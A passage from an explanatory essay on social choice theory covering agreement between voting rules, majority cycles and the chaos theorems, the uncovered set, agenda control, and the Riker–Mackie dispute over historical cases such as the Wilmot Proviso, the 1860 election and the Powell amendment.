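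Voting rules agree less reliably outside politics. According to *BallotRank* (2026), all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner, but only 73.62 percent of 22,309 polls on a free internet voting service did. In the remaining polls, pairwise majority produced no outright winner for another rule to match. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) treated 7,582 sets of rankings from sources such as sports results and music charts as elections. The rules often chose the same winner here too, though some datasets differed from the rest.

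### Close contests and divided oppositions

Calia and colleagues found that voting rules pick different winners mostly when the two leading candidates have similar Borda scores. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 election, for example, James Bray won under instant runoff and would have won under plurality and pairwise majority, but another candidate had 39,518 Borda points to his 39,424. Of the voters who ranked at least one of the two, 51 percent preferred Bray. Closeness also helps explain why disagreement between rules looks so common in theory. Simulations that assign voters random rankings leave the candidates nearly tied, and Calia and colleagues found more disagreement in them than on real ballots.

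In a close race, small details of the count can change the winner. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes a contest in which two candidates competing for second place were only 29 first-choice votes apart. A few write-in ballots made instant runoff and an ordinary two-candidate runoff produce different winners.

Voting rules can also pick different winners without a near tie. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first choices and Bob Kiss won the instant runoff. Andy Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 54 percent to 46 and Wright by 56 to 44, and he led comfortably in Borda points. But he had the fewest first choices when three candidates remained, so he was eliminated. The same thing happened to Nick Begich in Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022. On the ballots that Fox and Bruyns reproduce,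 he would have beaten the winner, Mary Peltola, by about 88,000 votes to 79,000, but he had fewer first choices than either Peltola or Sarah Palin. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that failures of this kind are rare.

Voting rules also differ in how moderate their winners tend to be. In simulations based on American survey data, *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) found that plurality tended to elect more extreme candidates than the ranked rules did. Under realistic conditions, the Borda count often chose winners closer to the median voter than instant runoff or pairwise majority did. Someone who knows roughly how opinion is distributed could therefore favor one kind of candidate by choosing the rule, even if the rules usually pick the same winner.

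### What agreement can support

If all the familiar rules choose the same alternative, the result did not depend on which of them was used, and Riker's first premise is no objection to that winner. Voters may still have voted insincerely, and the ballot may have left out a better alternative. But disagreement between rules is easier to detect than strategic voting, because anyone with the full rankings can apply several rules to them. Plurality ballots do not allow this check because each records only one name.

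A high average rate of agreement between voting rules does not justify a result on which they disagree. Kiss could not have defended his victory by saying that instant runoff elects the Condorcet winner about 98 percent of the time, because Burlington's ballots show that it did not do so there. Lopsided elections, in which few people would have disputed the winner anyway, also raise the average. In the example with 55 voters, majorities prefer both d and e to each of the other three alternatives. An official could reasonably report this, but could not say whether the voters want d or e without first choosing how to count the votes.

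## Majority cycles and the chaos theorems

Riker's second premise was that majority preferences can form a cycle. Most recorded elections have had a Condorcet winner, so cycles look like a small problem when there are only a handful of candidates. They are a bigger problem for policies, because there may be infinitely many of them and they can differ in several respects at once. In the decade before Riker's book, theorists proved that majority preferences over such policies almost always form cycles, and that these cycles include practically every policy, however extreme. These results became known as the chaos theorems.

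### Policies as points

Suppose a town has to decide how much to change its spending on schools and on police. Each possible decision is a point on a plane, with the change in school spending on the horizontal axis and the change in police spending on the vertical axis. Each voter has a favorite point and, in the simplest version of the model, prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it, regardless of direction.

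If the town were deciding only about schools, the median voter's favorite amount would beat every other. The median voter and everyone who wants less would vote against a higher amount, and the median voter and everyone who wants more would vote against a lower one. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* why a second issue changes this. With one issue, policies lie on a line and majorities can want to move a given policy in only one direction, but with two issues, policies lie on a plane and different majorities may want to move the same policy in different directions. One of Miller's diagrams shows five voters and a policy that four different majorities would each replace with something else.

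### Plott's symmetry condition

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when a policy in such a space cannot be beaten by any other in a majority vote. His condition is easiest to state with median lines, which have no more than half of the voters' favorites on either side. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) state the condition for an odd number of voters: a policy is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. If a median line misses the policy, a majority of voters have their favorites on or beyond that line, and all of them would prefer a small move straight toward it.

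The condition holds for five voters whose favorite policies are at (0,0), (1,1), (1,-1), (-1,1) and (-1,-1). Every median line passes through (0,0), so that policy beats every other by majority vote. If the voter at (1,1) moves to (2,2), (0,0) still wins, because his favorite is still in the same direction from it. But if he moves to (1,2) instead, three of the five voters prefer (-0.3, 0.2) to (0,0), and every policy now loses to at least one other.

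The other voters must therefore balance one another exactly, in opposite directions around the middle voter. On a line, voters always balance around the median voter, but on a plane a slight change in one person's taste can destroy the balance. A larger electorate must meet the same requirement. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended Plott's result to a continuous spread of voters. The share of voters who want to move the policy in any given range of directions must equal the share who want to move it in the opposite range. Real populations can at best come close to the perfect symmetry that would satisfy this condition.

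### The theorems of McKelvey and Schofield

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that majority cycles can cover the whole policy space, not just similar policies near the middle. If voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal point, the space has at least two dimensions, and no policy is unbeaten, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other.

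McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached nearly the same conclusion from much weaker assumptions. Voters' preferences need only be continuous, with no sudden jumps, and no two voters may have the same preferences throughout any small region. Almost any two points are then part of the same cycle. Norman Schofield proved another version in 1978 for smooth (differentiable) preferences. He also found conditions under which the path can be continuous, so that policy moves gradually. Jeffrey Banks later corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs.

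Three voters are enough to show how such a path works. Voter A's favorite is (0,0), B's is (6,0) and C's is (3,6). The town starts at (3,2), roughly in the middle of the three. In each vote, a new proposal faces the current policy. The table gives the square of each voter's distance from each policy, so voters prefer policies with lower numbers.

| Policy | A | B | C | Who votes for it over the policy above |
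|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,2) | 13 | 13 | 16 | Starting point |
| (3,-1) | 10 | 10 | 49 | A and B |
| (-2,2) | 8 | 68 | 41 | A and C |
| (9,7) | 130 | 58 | 37 | B and C |

After three votes, all three voters are worse off than at the start. They would vote unanimously to go back to (3,2), completing a cycle of four policies. Each of these three votes gives two voters a modest gain and the third a large loss, which can happen because majority voting depends on how many people gain, not on how much the others lose. As a result, the sum of the squared distances rises from 42 to 69, then 117 and finally 225.

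Nor does it help to start from the median on each issue, which here is (3,0). A and C both prefer (2,1).

McKelvey concluded that someone who knows every voter's preferences and controls the agenda could lead a group to any outcome he likes, including one that every member thinks is worse than the policy they already had. Riker emphasized this conclusion.

### Why a path is not a prediction

The theorems establish that such paths exist, but not that any group will follow one. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1982) blamed the theorems for "much mischief", but Feld and colleagues point out that McKelvey himself recognized most of the limits on his result. For a group to follow such a path, the agenda setter must know what everyone wants, and voters must be willing to change policy for a barely noticeable gain and vote without looking ahead.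 In the three-voter example, A and B each gain a little from the first vote and lose far more by the end. Either could have stopped the whole series by voting no. Rules of procedure can also block such paths.

Even if all of this favors the agenda setter, it is much harder for him to move policy away from the middle of the electorate than toward it. Feld and colleagues show this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its center marks the middle of the electorate, and its size measures how far the voters are from Plott's perfect balance, where the yolk would be a single point. A single vote can increase policy's distance from the center by at most twice the yolk's radius, but the agenda setter can reach any policy nearer the center than the current one in at most two votes.

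The yolk for the three voters is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their favorites, with a radius of about 1.85. The starting policy is 0.15 from the circle's center and (9,7) is 7.9 from it, so no route between them could be shorter than the three votes in the table. If a different electorate had its yolk in the same place but with a radius of only 0.1, getting from the same starting policy to (9,7) would take at least 39 votes. To come close to that minimum, the proposals would have to swing back and forth across the space, farther each time.

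How much the chaos theorems matter in practice therefore depends on how large yolks usually are. Feld and colleagues expected them to be small compared with the spread of voters. According to Miller's *In Search of the Uncovered Set* (2007), Craig Tovey supported this in 1990 by proving that if voters are a random sample from a population spread evenly around a center, the expected radius of the yolk approaches zero as the sample grows. In a large electorate of this kind, the theorems still hold, but an agenda setter could hardly exploit them. They matter more for a small committee, like the one in the example.

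### The uncovered set

If majority voting is not chaotic in practice, theorists need to explain where it leads. In 1980, Miller proposed that it leads to the uncovered set, which consists of the policies that no other policy covers. One policy covers another if it beats the other and also beats everything the other beats. In the example, (3,2) covers (9,7). All three voters prefer (3,2) to (9,7), so any policy that loses to (9,7) also loses to (3,2).

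A party competing for votes has little reason to propose a covered policy, because the policy that covers it beats every policy it beats and at least one more. An uncovered policy can defeat any rival either directly or by beating a third policy that beats the rival. Miller lists several competitive processes that appear to produce outcomes in the uncovered set, including elections between parties that want power and votes in which people look ahead.

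If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only uncovered policy. Otherwise the uncovered set lies within the area enclosed by the voters' favorites, which excludes (3,-1), (-2,2) and (9,7), the first three stops after the start of the path. With three voters the set may fill most or all of the triangle, so it rules out absurd results but doesn't predict much. With more voters it usually gets smaller. McKelvey showed in 1986 that it cannot extend beyond four yolk radii from the center, and Miller found in simulations that it typically extends only a little beyond two.

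For a long time nobody could work out the exact shape of the uncovered set for more than a few voters. William Bianco, Ivan Jeliazkov and Itai Sened solved this in 2004 with a computer program that searched a grid of points for uncovered ones. They applied it to the United States House of Representatives, using voting records to place members on two dimensions, one running from left to right and the other roughly regional. Mackie reproduces their results for the Democratic House of 1989–1990 and the Republican House of 1999–2000. He describes the uncovered set as a small region at or near the center that adequately predicts what Congress did.

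Miller reports that Bianco and his colleagues found the set to be much larger than earlier work had led them to expect. When the parties were polarized, it lay nearer the majority party than the middle of the chamber, and it could move noticeably when the parties' sizes changed slightly. The set still excluded most conceivable policies, which is evidence against chaos, but these findings give Mackie less support for the idea that majority voting finds a single center.

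In 2006 Bianco and his colleagues re-examined earlier laboratory experiments on group decisions. The experimenters had assigned each participant a favorite point and paid him according to how close the group's decision came to it. Theory seemed to predict that decisions would wander, but groups had mostly chosen policies near the middle, and no existing explanation fitted all the results. Mackie reports that the uncovered set correctly predicted 93 percent of the outcomes. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because some experimenters had placed the favorite points around a circle, which makes the uncovered set large and outcomes more likely to fall inside it. Stronger evidence is that outcomes tended to fall toward the middle of the set, which its size alone would not explain.

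The model is less reassuring when a group is simply dividing money, because the uncovered set is then about as large as the area spanned by the voters' favorite outcomes, and almost any division remains possible. Mackie points out that some legislatures still settle such disputes stably by giving every member a share, perhaps because members care about fairness.

### How often majorities cycle

Evidence about policies in a continuous space is scarce, because researchers seldom know what voters think of every possible policy. There is much more evidence about choices among a few candidates. The traditional estimate of how often such choices produce cycles is based on no data, only on the assumption that every voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, which theorists call an impartial culture. Three voters can rank three candidates in 216 ways, if no one is indifferent, and 12 of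 these produce a cycle, or 5.6 percent. The probability rises with the number of voters, to a limit of about 8.8 percent. It rises faster with the number of candidates. In simulations with 25 voters, it was 24 percent for five candidates and nearly 48 percent for ten.

These figures made cycles look common because they assume an impartial culture, which is close to a worst case. In such a culture, each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two candidates, so the majorities are tiny and can easily form a cycle. If each of a million voters instead had a 51 percent chance of preferring x to y, x would win by 20,000 votes on average. Chance would typically change that margin by only about 1,000 votes, so the result would almost certainly reflect the voters' slight tendency to prefer x.

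List reports two results that make this precise. Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman showed in 2003 that an impartial culture maximizes the probability of cycles. List and Goodin had shown in 2001 that the slightest systematic departure from an impartial culture can make that probability fall to zero as the electorate grows. But a large electorate would almost certainly cycle if the three rankings in the school-aid example were each slightly more common than the other three possible rankings. A population would need a peculiar mix of opinions to lean that way, and List considers such cases contrived.

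Most counts of real cycles support this more optimistic view:

| Data | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|
| 265 elections of all sizes, collected from 37 studies | 9.4% |
| 883 three-candidate contests, taken from ballots of the Electoral Reform Society in Britain | 0.7% |
| Internet polls with at least 10 votes | 17% |
| Internet polls with at least 100 votes | 2.1% |
| Internet polls with at least 300 votes | 1.2% |

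The first figure is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about elections that have cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the free voting service that hosted the polls, analyzed 10,354 of them on nonpolitical questions. His figures fall steeply as the number of voters grows, which the theory predicts when opinions are not perfectly balanced. This helps explain why Condorcet winners are much less common in internet polls than in American ranked-choice elections.

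The known cycles in American elections were also very close. In the Minneapolis city council election of 2021, voters in Ward 2 preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon, Gordon to Robin Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab, all by narrow margins. In the Oakland school election of 2022, one candidate in the cycle led another by 11,370 votes to 11,322. In such cases, a few dozen voters changing their minds could have produced a Condorcet winner.

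Mackie concludes that cycles hardly matter in mass electorates. He relies on his own survey of the evidence and on work by Regenwetter and colleagues, who studied the measured preferences of real voters. They also think a different problem may matter more. A legislature is small, so its members' rankings may differ from the public's just by the luck of who gets elected. This could make a parliament unrepresentative even if neither it nor the public has a cycle.

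The data fit Mackie's conclusion well for elections with few candidates, but they don't directly test the chaos theorems. A candidate who beats four others on the ballot may still lose to a platform that nobody offered, and by McKelvey's theorem such a platform almost always exists if voters care about more than one issue. The two findings are compatible because the platforms that would beat the candidate are usually also close to the middle, at least in a large electorate with a small yolk. A Condorcet winner among five candidates is therefore good evidence that voters preferred that person to the other four, but weaker evidence that they wanted everything in the winner's program.

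### Miller's defense of cycles

Riker and Mackie both regard cycles as bad for democracy but disagree about how common they are. Miller argued in 1983 that cycles are common and useful. As Mackie explains it, Miller's argument starts from a familiar theory about why some democracies are stable. In a society where people's loyalties cut across one another, someone may lose on environmental questions and win on taxes. His opponents on one issue are his allies on another, so he has reason to be moderate and put up with defeats.

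Miller added that such a society contains a great variety of rankings, so it resembles an impartial culture and cycles are likely. If majorities cycle, a group that loses on an issue can hope to win on it later, even if nobody changes his mind, because another majority could overturn the decision. This gives the losers a reason to keep taking part in elections and not to turn against the system.

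Mackie replies that Miller cannot claim both that cycling gives extreme minorities hope of winning and that outcomes stay near the center. If cycles extend through the whole space, an extreme minority can hope to win, but so can every other extreme minority, and the results are arbitrary. The chance of a later victory would matter less to people than their resentment at being governed by policies most of them oppose. Miller had answered this worry by pointing out that voters who look ahead keep outcomes in the uncovered set, near the center. But then an extreme minority has almost no chance of getting its way, and cycling loses the special benefit Miller claims for it.

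Mackie also argues that coalitions can change without any cycle. Among the five voters on the die, the one in the middle can form six different majorities of three, and each would choose the middle voter's favorite policy. A voter at a corner can therefore be on the winning side some of the time, even though policy stays the same.

Mackie's reply is persuasive about Miller's mechanism, particularly since the impartial culture on which Miller relied turned out to be a worst case, but it does less to explain why losers accept defeat. A corner voter may find little consolation in joining a coalition that does what the middle voter wants. In the polarized House that Bianco and his colleagues studied, losers had something better to hope for, since winning a majority of seats would pull the likely outcomes toward their party. That prospect gave them a reason to contest the next election, but it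 depended on a change in who held the seats, not on a cycle.

### Cycles that are not ties

Defenders of cycles sometimes treat the alternatives in them as roughly equal, so that a group could reasonably choose any one. This is true of the three school bills, where each bill wins one contest and loses another by the same margin. Mackie shows that it is false in general with a profile of 99 voters:

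| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 49 | Z | X | Y |
| 49 | Y | Z | X |

In a group of 99 voters, X beats Y by 50 votes to 49, Y beats Z by 50 to 49, and Z beats X by 98 to 1. If the group votes on Y against Z and then puts the winner against X, it will choose X, although all but one of its members prefer Z. Treating the three alternatives as equal would ignore the near-unanimous preference that makes this result objectionable.

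Mackie thinks Z is the proper winner, and the Borda count agrees, with 147 points for Z, 99 for Y and 51 for X. He is not quite right that the Young-Kemeny rule also identifies Z. That rule looks for the collective ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. Z-X-Y and Y-Z-X each agree with 197 of them, so Y and Z tie for first place. Y and Z also have the same number of first choices. X clearly loses under all of these rules, but only the Borda count puts Z ahead of Y. The cycle depends on the one voter who ranks X first. If she swapped her other two choices, Z would beat both rivals and be the Condorcet winner.

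## Agenda control and the institutions that stop cycling

Legislatures seldom reverse their own decisions, even though McKelvey's theorem implies that nearly every policy would lose to some other. Gordon Tullock (1981), in *Why so much stability*, attributed this stability to logrolling, in which members trade votes. A member from a farming district supports a colleague's new harbor in return for a vote on crop prices, and the bargain settles both questions. Critics replied that nothing enforces such bargains. Once the harbor bill has passed, the colleague can break her promise, or someone left out of the bargain can offer her a better deal.

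Grofman and Uhlaner report that observers almost never see cyclical majorities, but this is weaker evidence about members' preferences than it seems. In the schools example, Congress decides after only two votes, so members never vote on the third pair of alternatives, which would complete the cycle. Majority preferences can therefore cycle without a cycle appearing in the votes, and the apparent order may come from the rules that decide which votes take place.

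### Structure-induced equilibrium

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle developed the idea of a structure-induced equilibrium in 1979, and again with Barry Weingast in 1981. It is an outcome that is stable because procedural rules stop anyone from proposing the alternatives that would beat it. Their models drew on the United States Congress, where each committee drafts bills on the subjects in its jurisdiction. A germaneness rule requires amendments to stay on the subject of the bill. The order of votes also matters, because the last vote is usually between the amended bill and existing policy.

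The three voters from the chaos theorems illustrate these rules. A's favorite policy is (0,0), B's is (6,0) and C's is (3,6), where the first number is the change in school spending and the second is the change in police spending. Suppose the town must vote on one issue at a time. The voters want changes of 0, 6 and 3 for schools, so the median, 3, beats every other amount. They want 0, 0 and 6 for police, so the median, 0, wins. The town ends at (3,0) wherever it starts, and no proposal to change only one of the two amounts can then win.

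A proposal to change both kinds of spending at once could defeat (3,0). A and C prefer (2,1), for example, because it is closer to each of their favorite policies. The policy (3,0) is stable only because the procedure forbids such proposals.

The order of votes provides a separate safeguard. If the rules required a final vote between the surviving proposal and the original policy, a town that started at (3,2) could not end up at (9,7), because all three voters prefer (3,2).

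Rules that prevent cycles can give some members more power than others. Suppose B is the only member of the schools committee, and police spending stays at 0.

| Current policy on schools | Committee's power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | It must send a bill to the floor, where anyone may amend it | 3 |
| 5 | It may refuse to send a bill | 5 |
| 0 | It may send a bill that nobody can amend | Just under 6 |

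In the second case, B blocks any bill because he prefers 5 to the median. In the third, he proposes 5.9, and C votes for it because 5.9 is slightly closer than 0 to C's favorite amount, 3. B gets almost exactly what he wants, with a majority behind him and no cycle anywhere. (The organizers of a public consultation on AI hold a similar power when they write its questions.)

Mackie argues that equal access to the agenda would prevent such agenda control. It would remove B's advantage, but if anyone may propose anything, A can propose (2,1), and the procedure no longer protects (3,0). Mackie can accept this because he thinks majority voting stays near the center even without such protection. His remedy is therefore safer in a large electorate than in a committee of three.

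### Whether institutions inherit the instability

Riker accepted that institutions produce stability but doubted that it would last. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), he contrasted an older political science, which studied institutions, with a newer one that studied values and tastes. He recommended a return to institutions, but warned that people who expect a procedure to favor a certain outcome will judge the procedure by that outcome, so those who disagree about outcomes will disagree about the procedure too. He called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants".

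To illustrate the argument, suppose the same three voters are choosing among three procedures and foresee where each would lead. They could vote on the issues separately, take the average of their favorite policies, or hand both issues to a committee that they expect to choose (2,1). The table again gives squared distances.

| Procedure | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | (3,0) | 9 | 9 | 36 |
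| Average | (3,2) | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Committee | (2,1) | 5 | 17 | 26 |

A and B prefer separate votes to the average, B and C prefer the average to the committee, and A and C prefer the committee to separate votes. Majority preference therefore cycles among the procedures, as it did among the policies.

One reply is that procedures are hard to change. The House of Representatives, for example, needs a supermajority to suspend its rules. If the three voters could change their procedure only by unanimous vote, they would keep whichever one they started with, since every change makes somebody worse off. This explains why institutions last, but it also makes the outcome depend on which procedure the group started with.

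Another reply is that people choose standing rules under uncertainty. A rule may govern hundreds of decisions, and a member who gains from it this year may lose from it the next. If she cannot tell which outcomes it will favor, she has to judge it on other grounds, such as whether it is fair or saves time. People who disagree about policy may well agree on those grounds. This reply works for rules that last for decades, but it fails when members choose a procedure for a single bill and everyone can see who will benefit.

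Shepsle (2016) later explained in *The Rules of the Game* that some theorists do not treat rules as fixed. They see an institution as part of a larger equilibrium of behavior, in which people keep to the rules because it is in their interest as long as others do the same. This view answers Riker's complaint that someone has to explain where the rules come from, but it does not make the rules permanent. In *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) point out that people break, reinterpret and revise rules, and ask whether rules are "too wobbly a foundation" for the study of institutions.

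Riker's argument shows that a procedure can be as contestable as a policy, but not that groups will contest it often. In *Why so much stability*, a reply to Tullock under the same title, Koford (1982) argued that legislatures show regularities that equilibrium models can describe. Riker also wanted political scientists to look for regularities in institutions. If a legislature's rules change slowly, that may be enough to predict what it will do. But it isn't enough to show that the people want the result, because a lasting rule can keep in place a policy that a majority would replace.

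### Heresthetic

Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by restructuring a choice. A 2002 review of Iain McLean's *Rational Choice and British Politics* contrasts it with rhetoric, the art of persuasion. A politician using rhetoric tries to change what people want, whereas one using heresthetic changes the question so that people vote differently even though their preferences stay the same. *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Epstein and Shvetsova 2002) describes heresthetic as a way for losers to become winners.

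Adding a dimension is one way to do this. Suppose the town has only ever argued about schools and has settled on 3, the amount C wants. A wants less but cannot get a majority for it. If A adds police spending to the proposal, he can offer C (2,1), which moves school spending one unit away from what C wants and police spending one unit closer. C accepts, and A gets lower school spending without changing anyone's mind about schools.

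Riker's own example, in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (1984), is how the Constitutional Convention of 1787 settled on a method for choosing the president. The delegates voted three times for election by the national legislature, and that method was still in the next-to-last draft. Its opponents, led by James Wilson and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, kept proposing new alternatives. They eventually won with a plan for electors, chosen as each state legislature prescribed, to pick the president, and for the House of Representatives to decide if nobody had a majority. Riker reports that some of the methods were in a cycle, which gave the losing side a chance to win by introducing another alternative.

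Persuasion was also a cause, along with the invention of a new alternative. Riker describes James Madison as having been "converted" to Wilson's view that a president chosen by the legislature could not be independent of it. That view gave Madison a reason to change sides, which a new alternative alone would not have done. In real decisions, people often try to persuade each other and restructure the choice at the same time, so a change in the outcome does not show which one caused it.

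### The Wilmot Proviso

Riker's most ambitious use of these ideas was a history of American politics before the Civil War. The Democrats mainly represented farming interests and the Whigs commercial ones, and both parties had members in the North and the South. In Riker's account, Democratic leaders kept slavery off the agenda with the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which let them win on economic questions. Northern Whigs then looked for an issue that would split the Democrats and settled on slavery. Riker regarded the Wilmot Proviso of 1846 as their first attempt to create a cycle and Lincoln's election in 1860 as their last and most successful.

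Mackie re-examined these cases in *Democracy Defended*. When President James Polk asked Congress for money to begin acquiring the northern half of Mexico, northern Democrats in the House moved an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to prohibit slavery in the new lands. The House therefore had three alternatives: no appropriation, the appropriation alone, and the appropriation with the proviso. Riker claimed that majority preferences among them formed a cycle.

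Since the House voted to add the proviso, such a cycle requires two other majorities, one that preferred the plain appropriation to nothing and one that preferred nothing to the appropriation with the proviso. Any two majorities share at least one member, so the House must have contained members with each of these rankings:

| Likely holders | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | With proviso | Plain | Nothing |
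| Southern Democrats | Plain | Nothing | With proviso |
| Northern Whigs opposed to the war | Nothing | With proviso | Plain |

This guess follows the pattern of the three school bills and is not absurd. American Battlefield Trust's *The Wilmot Proviso* concludes from the votes that southerners preferred no new territory to territory without slavery.

However, the recorded votes do not support the cycle. New World Encyclopedia's *Wilmot Proviso* reports that the House added the proviso by 83 votes to 64, defeated a motion to set the whole bill aside by 94 to 78, and passed the amended bill by 85 to 80. On these votes, the appropriation with the proviso beat both its rivals, so it was the Condorcet winner. In *Unmanipulating the manipulation* (2009), Mackie says that Riker misread the vote in the congressional record and that a corrected reading shows no cycle.

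The last margin was so narrow that if three members had changed sides, a majority would have preferred no bill to the amended one, and the cycle could have been real. A defender of Riker might also say that some northern Whigs voted for the bill only to embarrass the Democrats, but he would then be using a guess about the Whigs' motives to overturn the best evidence of their preferences.

Riker also claimed that the House's least-favored alternative, no appropriation, won at first. Mackie attributes this to "mischiefs and blunders". In the Senate, Democrats hoped to remove the proviso and send the bill back to the House. John Davis, a Whig from Massachusetts, held the floor so that the Senate would run out of time to do this and have to accept or reject the bill as it stood. According to *Wilmot Proviso (1846)*, the Senate adjourned without acting, and in 1847 the House agreed to a new appropriation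 without the proviso.

Mackie is right that this needed no cycle, but one man still used the timetable to affect a decision, which gives some support to Riker's premise about agendas. The story of a Whig plot is harder to defend, since northern Democrats moved the proviso for their own reason. It let them support the war without supporting the spread of slavery.

### The election of 1860

In the 1860 presidential election, Abraham Lincoln, the Republican, won about 40 percent of the popular vote. Stephen Douglas, a northern Democrat, won 29 percent, John Breckinridge, a southern Democrat, won 18, and John Bell of the Constitutional Union party won 13. Each voter voted for only one candidate, so Riker had to estimate how they ranked the others. In his estimate, Douglas would have beaten Lincoln head-to-head, Lincoln would have beaten Bell, and Bell would have beaten Douglas. Mackie (2009),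 in his chapter on Lincoln's election, notes that the estimate also made the winner depend on the voting rule, which made 1860 a perfect illustration of Riker's case.

In *Antebellum politics concluded*, Mackie (2009) re-estimated the rankings from the histories and ideologies of the four parties. With these rankings, Douglas wins under pairwise majority, the Borda count, a runoff and two other rules. Four of the five rules produce the same complete order: Douglas, Lincoln, Bell, Breckinridge.

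In both reconstructions, Douglas would have beaten Lincoln and Lincoln would have beaten Bell. They differ on whether Bell would have beaten Douglas. If all of Breckinridge's voters preferred Bell to Douglas, which is plausible because their party had split from Douglas's, Bell would start with 31 percent to Douglas's 29. He would then win if about half of the 40 percent who voted for Lincoln preferred him to Douglas. Riker's cycle thus depends on how Lincoln's voters ranked Bell and Douglas, which no survey recorded.

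Riker's other point holds even without the cycle. If Mackie's estimate is right, voters would have chosen Douglas over any single opponent, yet he came last in the electoral college, behind Bell. Plurality voting did not count the preferences of people who ranked Douglas above Lincoln but voted for someone else. Mackie answers that democrats need not defend a presidential system designed to restrain majorities. That is a fair defense of democracy in general, but it would not have supported a claim by Lincoln that the people preferred him to Douglas.

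### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the House considered a bill to pay for school construction. The Powell amendment, named after Representative Adam Clayton Powell of New York, denied the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker argued that most members had wanted school aid and that the bill failed because of the amendment.

An invented House of 100 members shows how hard it is to check this claim:

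| Members | Amendment | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| 31 who want aid and desegregation | Yes | Yes |
| 16 who mainly want aid | No | Yes |
| 30 southern Democrats | No | No |
| 23 opponents of aid | Yes | No |

The amendment passes by 54 votes to 46, and the amended bill fails by 53 to 47. At least three different sets of preferences would produce these ballots.

The opponents of aid may have liked the original bill least, perhaps because they favored desegregation. If the southern Democrats would have accepted the original bill, there was a majority cycle in which the amended bill beat the original, the original beat no aid by 77 to 23, and no aid beat the amended bill.

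Alternatively, the opponents may have disliked the amended bill most and voted for the amendment so that the bill would fail. If so, the original bill was the Condorcet winner, and strategic voting defeated it.

A third possibility is that most of the southern Democrats opposed any federal aid to schools. If 28 of the 30 did, no aid would have beaten the original bill by 51 to 49. No aid would then have been the Condorcet winner, and the amendment would not have changed the outcome. The House could have distinguished this case from the others by voting between the original bill and no aid, but the amendment had already replaced the original.

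Riker at first offered the cycle and strategic voting as alternative explanations. He later dropped the cycle, revised his estimate of members' preferences, and relied on strategic voting. This raised a new difficulty, because other members could also vote strategically in response. In the invented House, five of the 31 members who wanted both aid and desegregation could have saved the original bill by voting against the amendment. Riker answered that such members could not vote that way because their constituents would have punished them, even though the vote would have served those constituents' aims.

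In *Assuming irrational actors* (2009), Mackie tests this answer against a second vote. When the same issues came up in 1957, the same legislators who had failed to vote strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 voted strategically. Mackie thinks this "destroys" Riker's explanation. It shows that their constituents did not make such a vote impossible. But some pressure from constituents may have been real, since 1956 was an election year and 1957 was not, and by 1957 members had seen what the amendment could do to a bill. Mackie's own account builds on a model that Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers published in 1990.

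### Cycles in preferences nobody recorded

The dispute over the Wilmot Proviso is largely about what the record contains, and there Mackie has the stronger case. The other two disputes depend almost entirely on how each author inferred preferences. Voters never faced a choice between just Bell and Douglas in 1860, or between the original bill and no aid in 1956, so Riker had to estimate those preferences to find his cycles.

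This is especially awkward for Riker. *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* (2009), Mackie's chapter on Riker's conclusions, argues that the whole case against populism depends on the claim that votes do not clearly reveal preferences, and that the summary of that case relies on the 1860 election for evidence. But to find a cycle in 1860, Riker needed more detail about voters' preferences than their ballots revealed. If historians can recover such preferences well enough to find cycles, they can sometimes find a Condorcet winner too.

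Mackie faces a milder version of the same problem, since his rankings for 1860 are also estimates. Melvin Hinich, a political scientist who reviewed *Democracy Defended*, called his treatment of social choice research "excessively argumentative". But Mackie has less to prove than Riker. To support his claim that nobody has demonstrated a cycle in an actual legislature, he only has to show that each vote can reasonably be explained without one. Re-examining the cases Riker chose cannot settle whether such cycles are rare in legislatures.

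## Strategic voting and what ballots reveal

Riker came to blame the defeat of the 1956 school bill on strategic voting, in which people cast ballots that differ from their true rankings to get a better result. The theologians at the reception voted strategically when they pretended to prefer vodka to beer. Strategic voting can change who wins, but it matters more to Riker's argument that it makes ballots an unreliable record of what people want.

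### A strategic vote and its answer

Suppose five people use the Borda count to choose among A, B and C, with two points for a first place and one for a second. Three people rank the options A-B-C, and the other two rank them B-C-A.

| The three report | The two report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C (sincere) | B-C-A (sincere) | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| A-C-B | B-C-A (sincere) | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
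| A-C-B | C-B-A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |
| A-B-C (sincere) | C-B-A | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |

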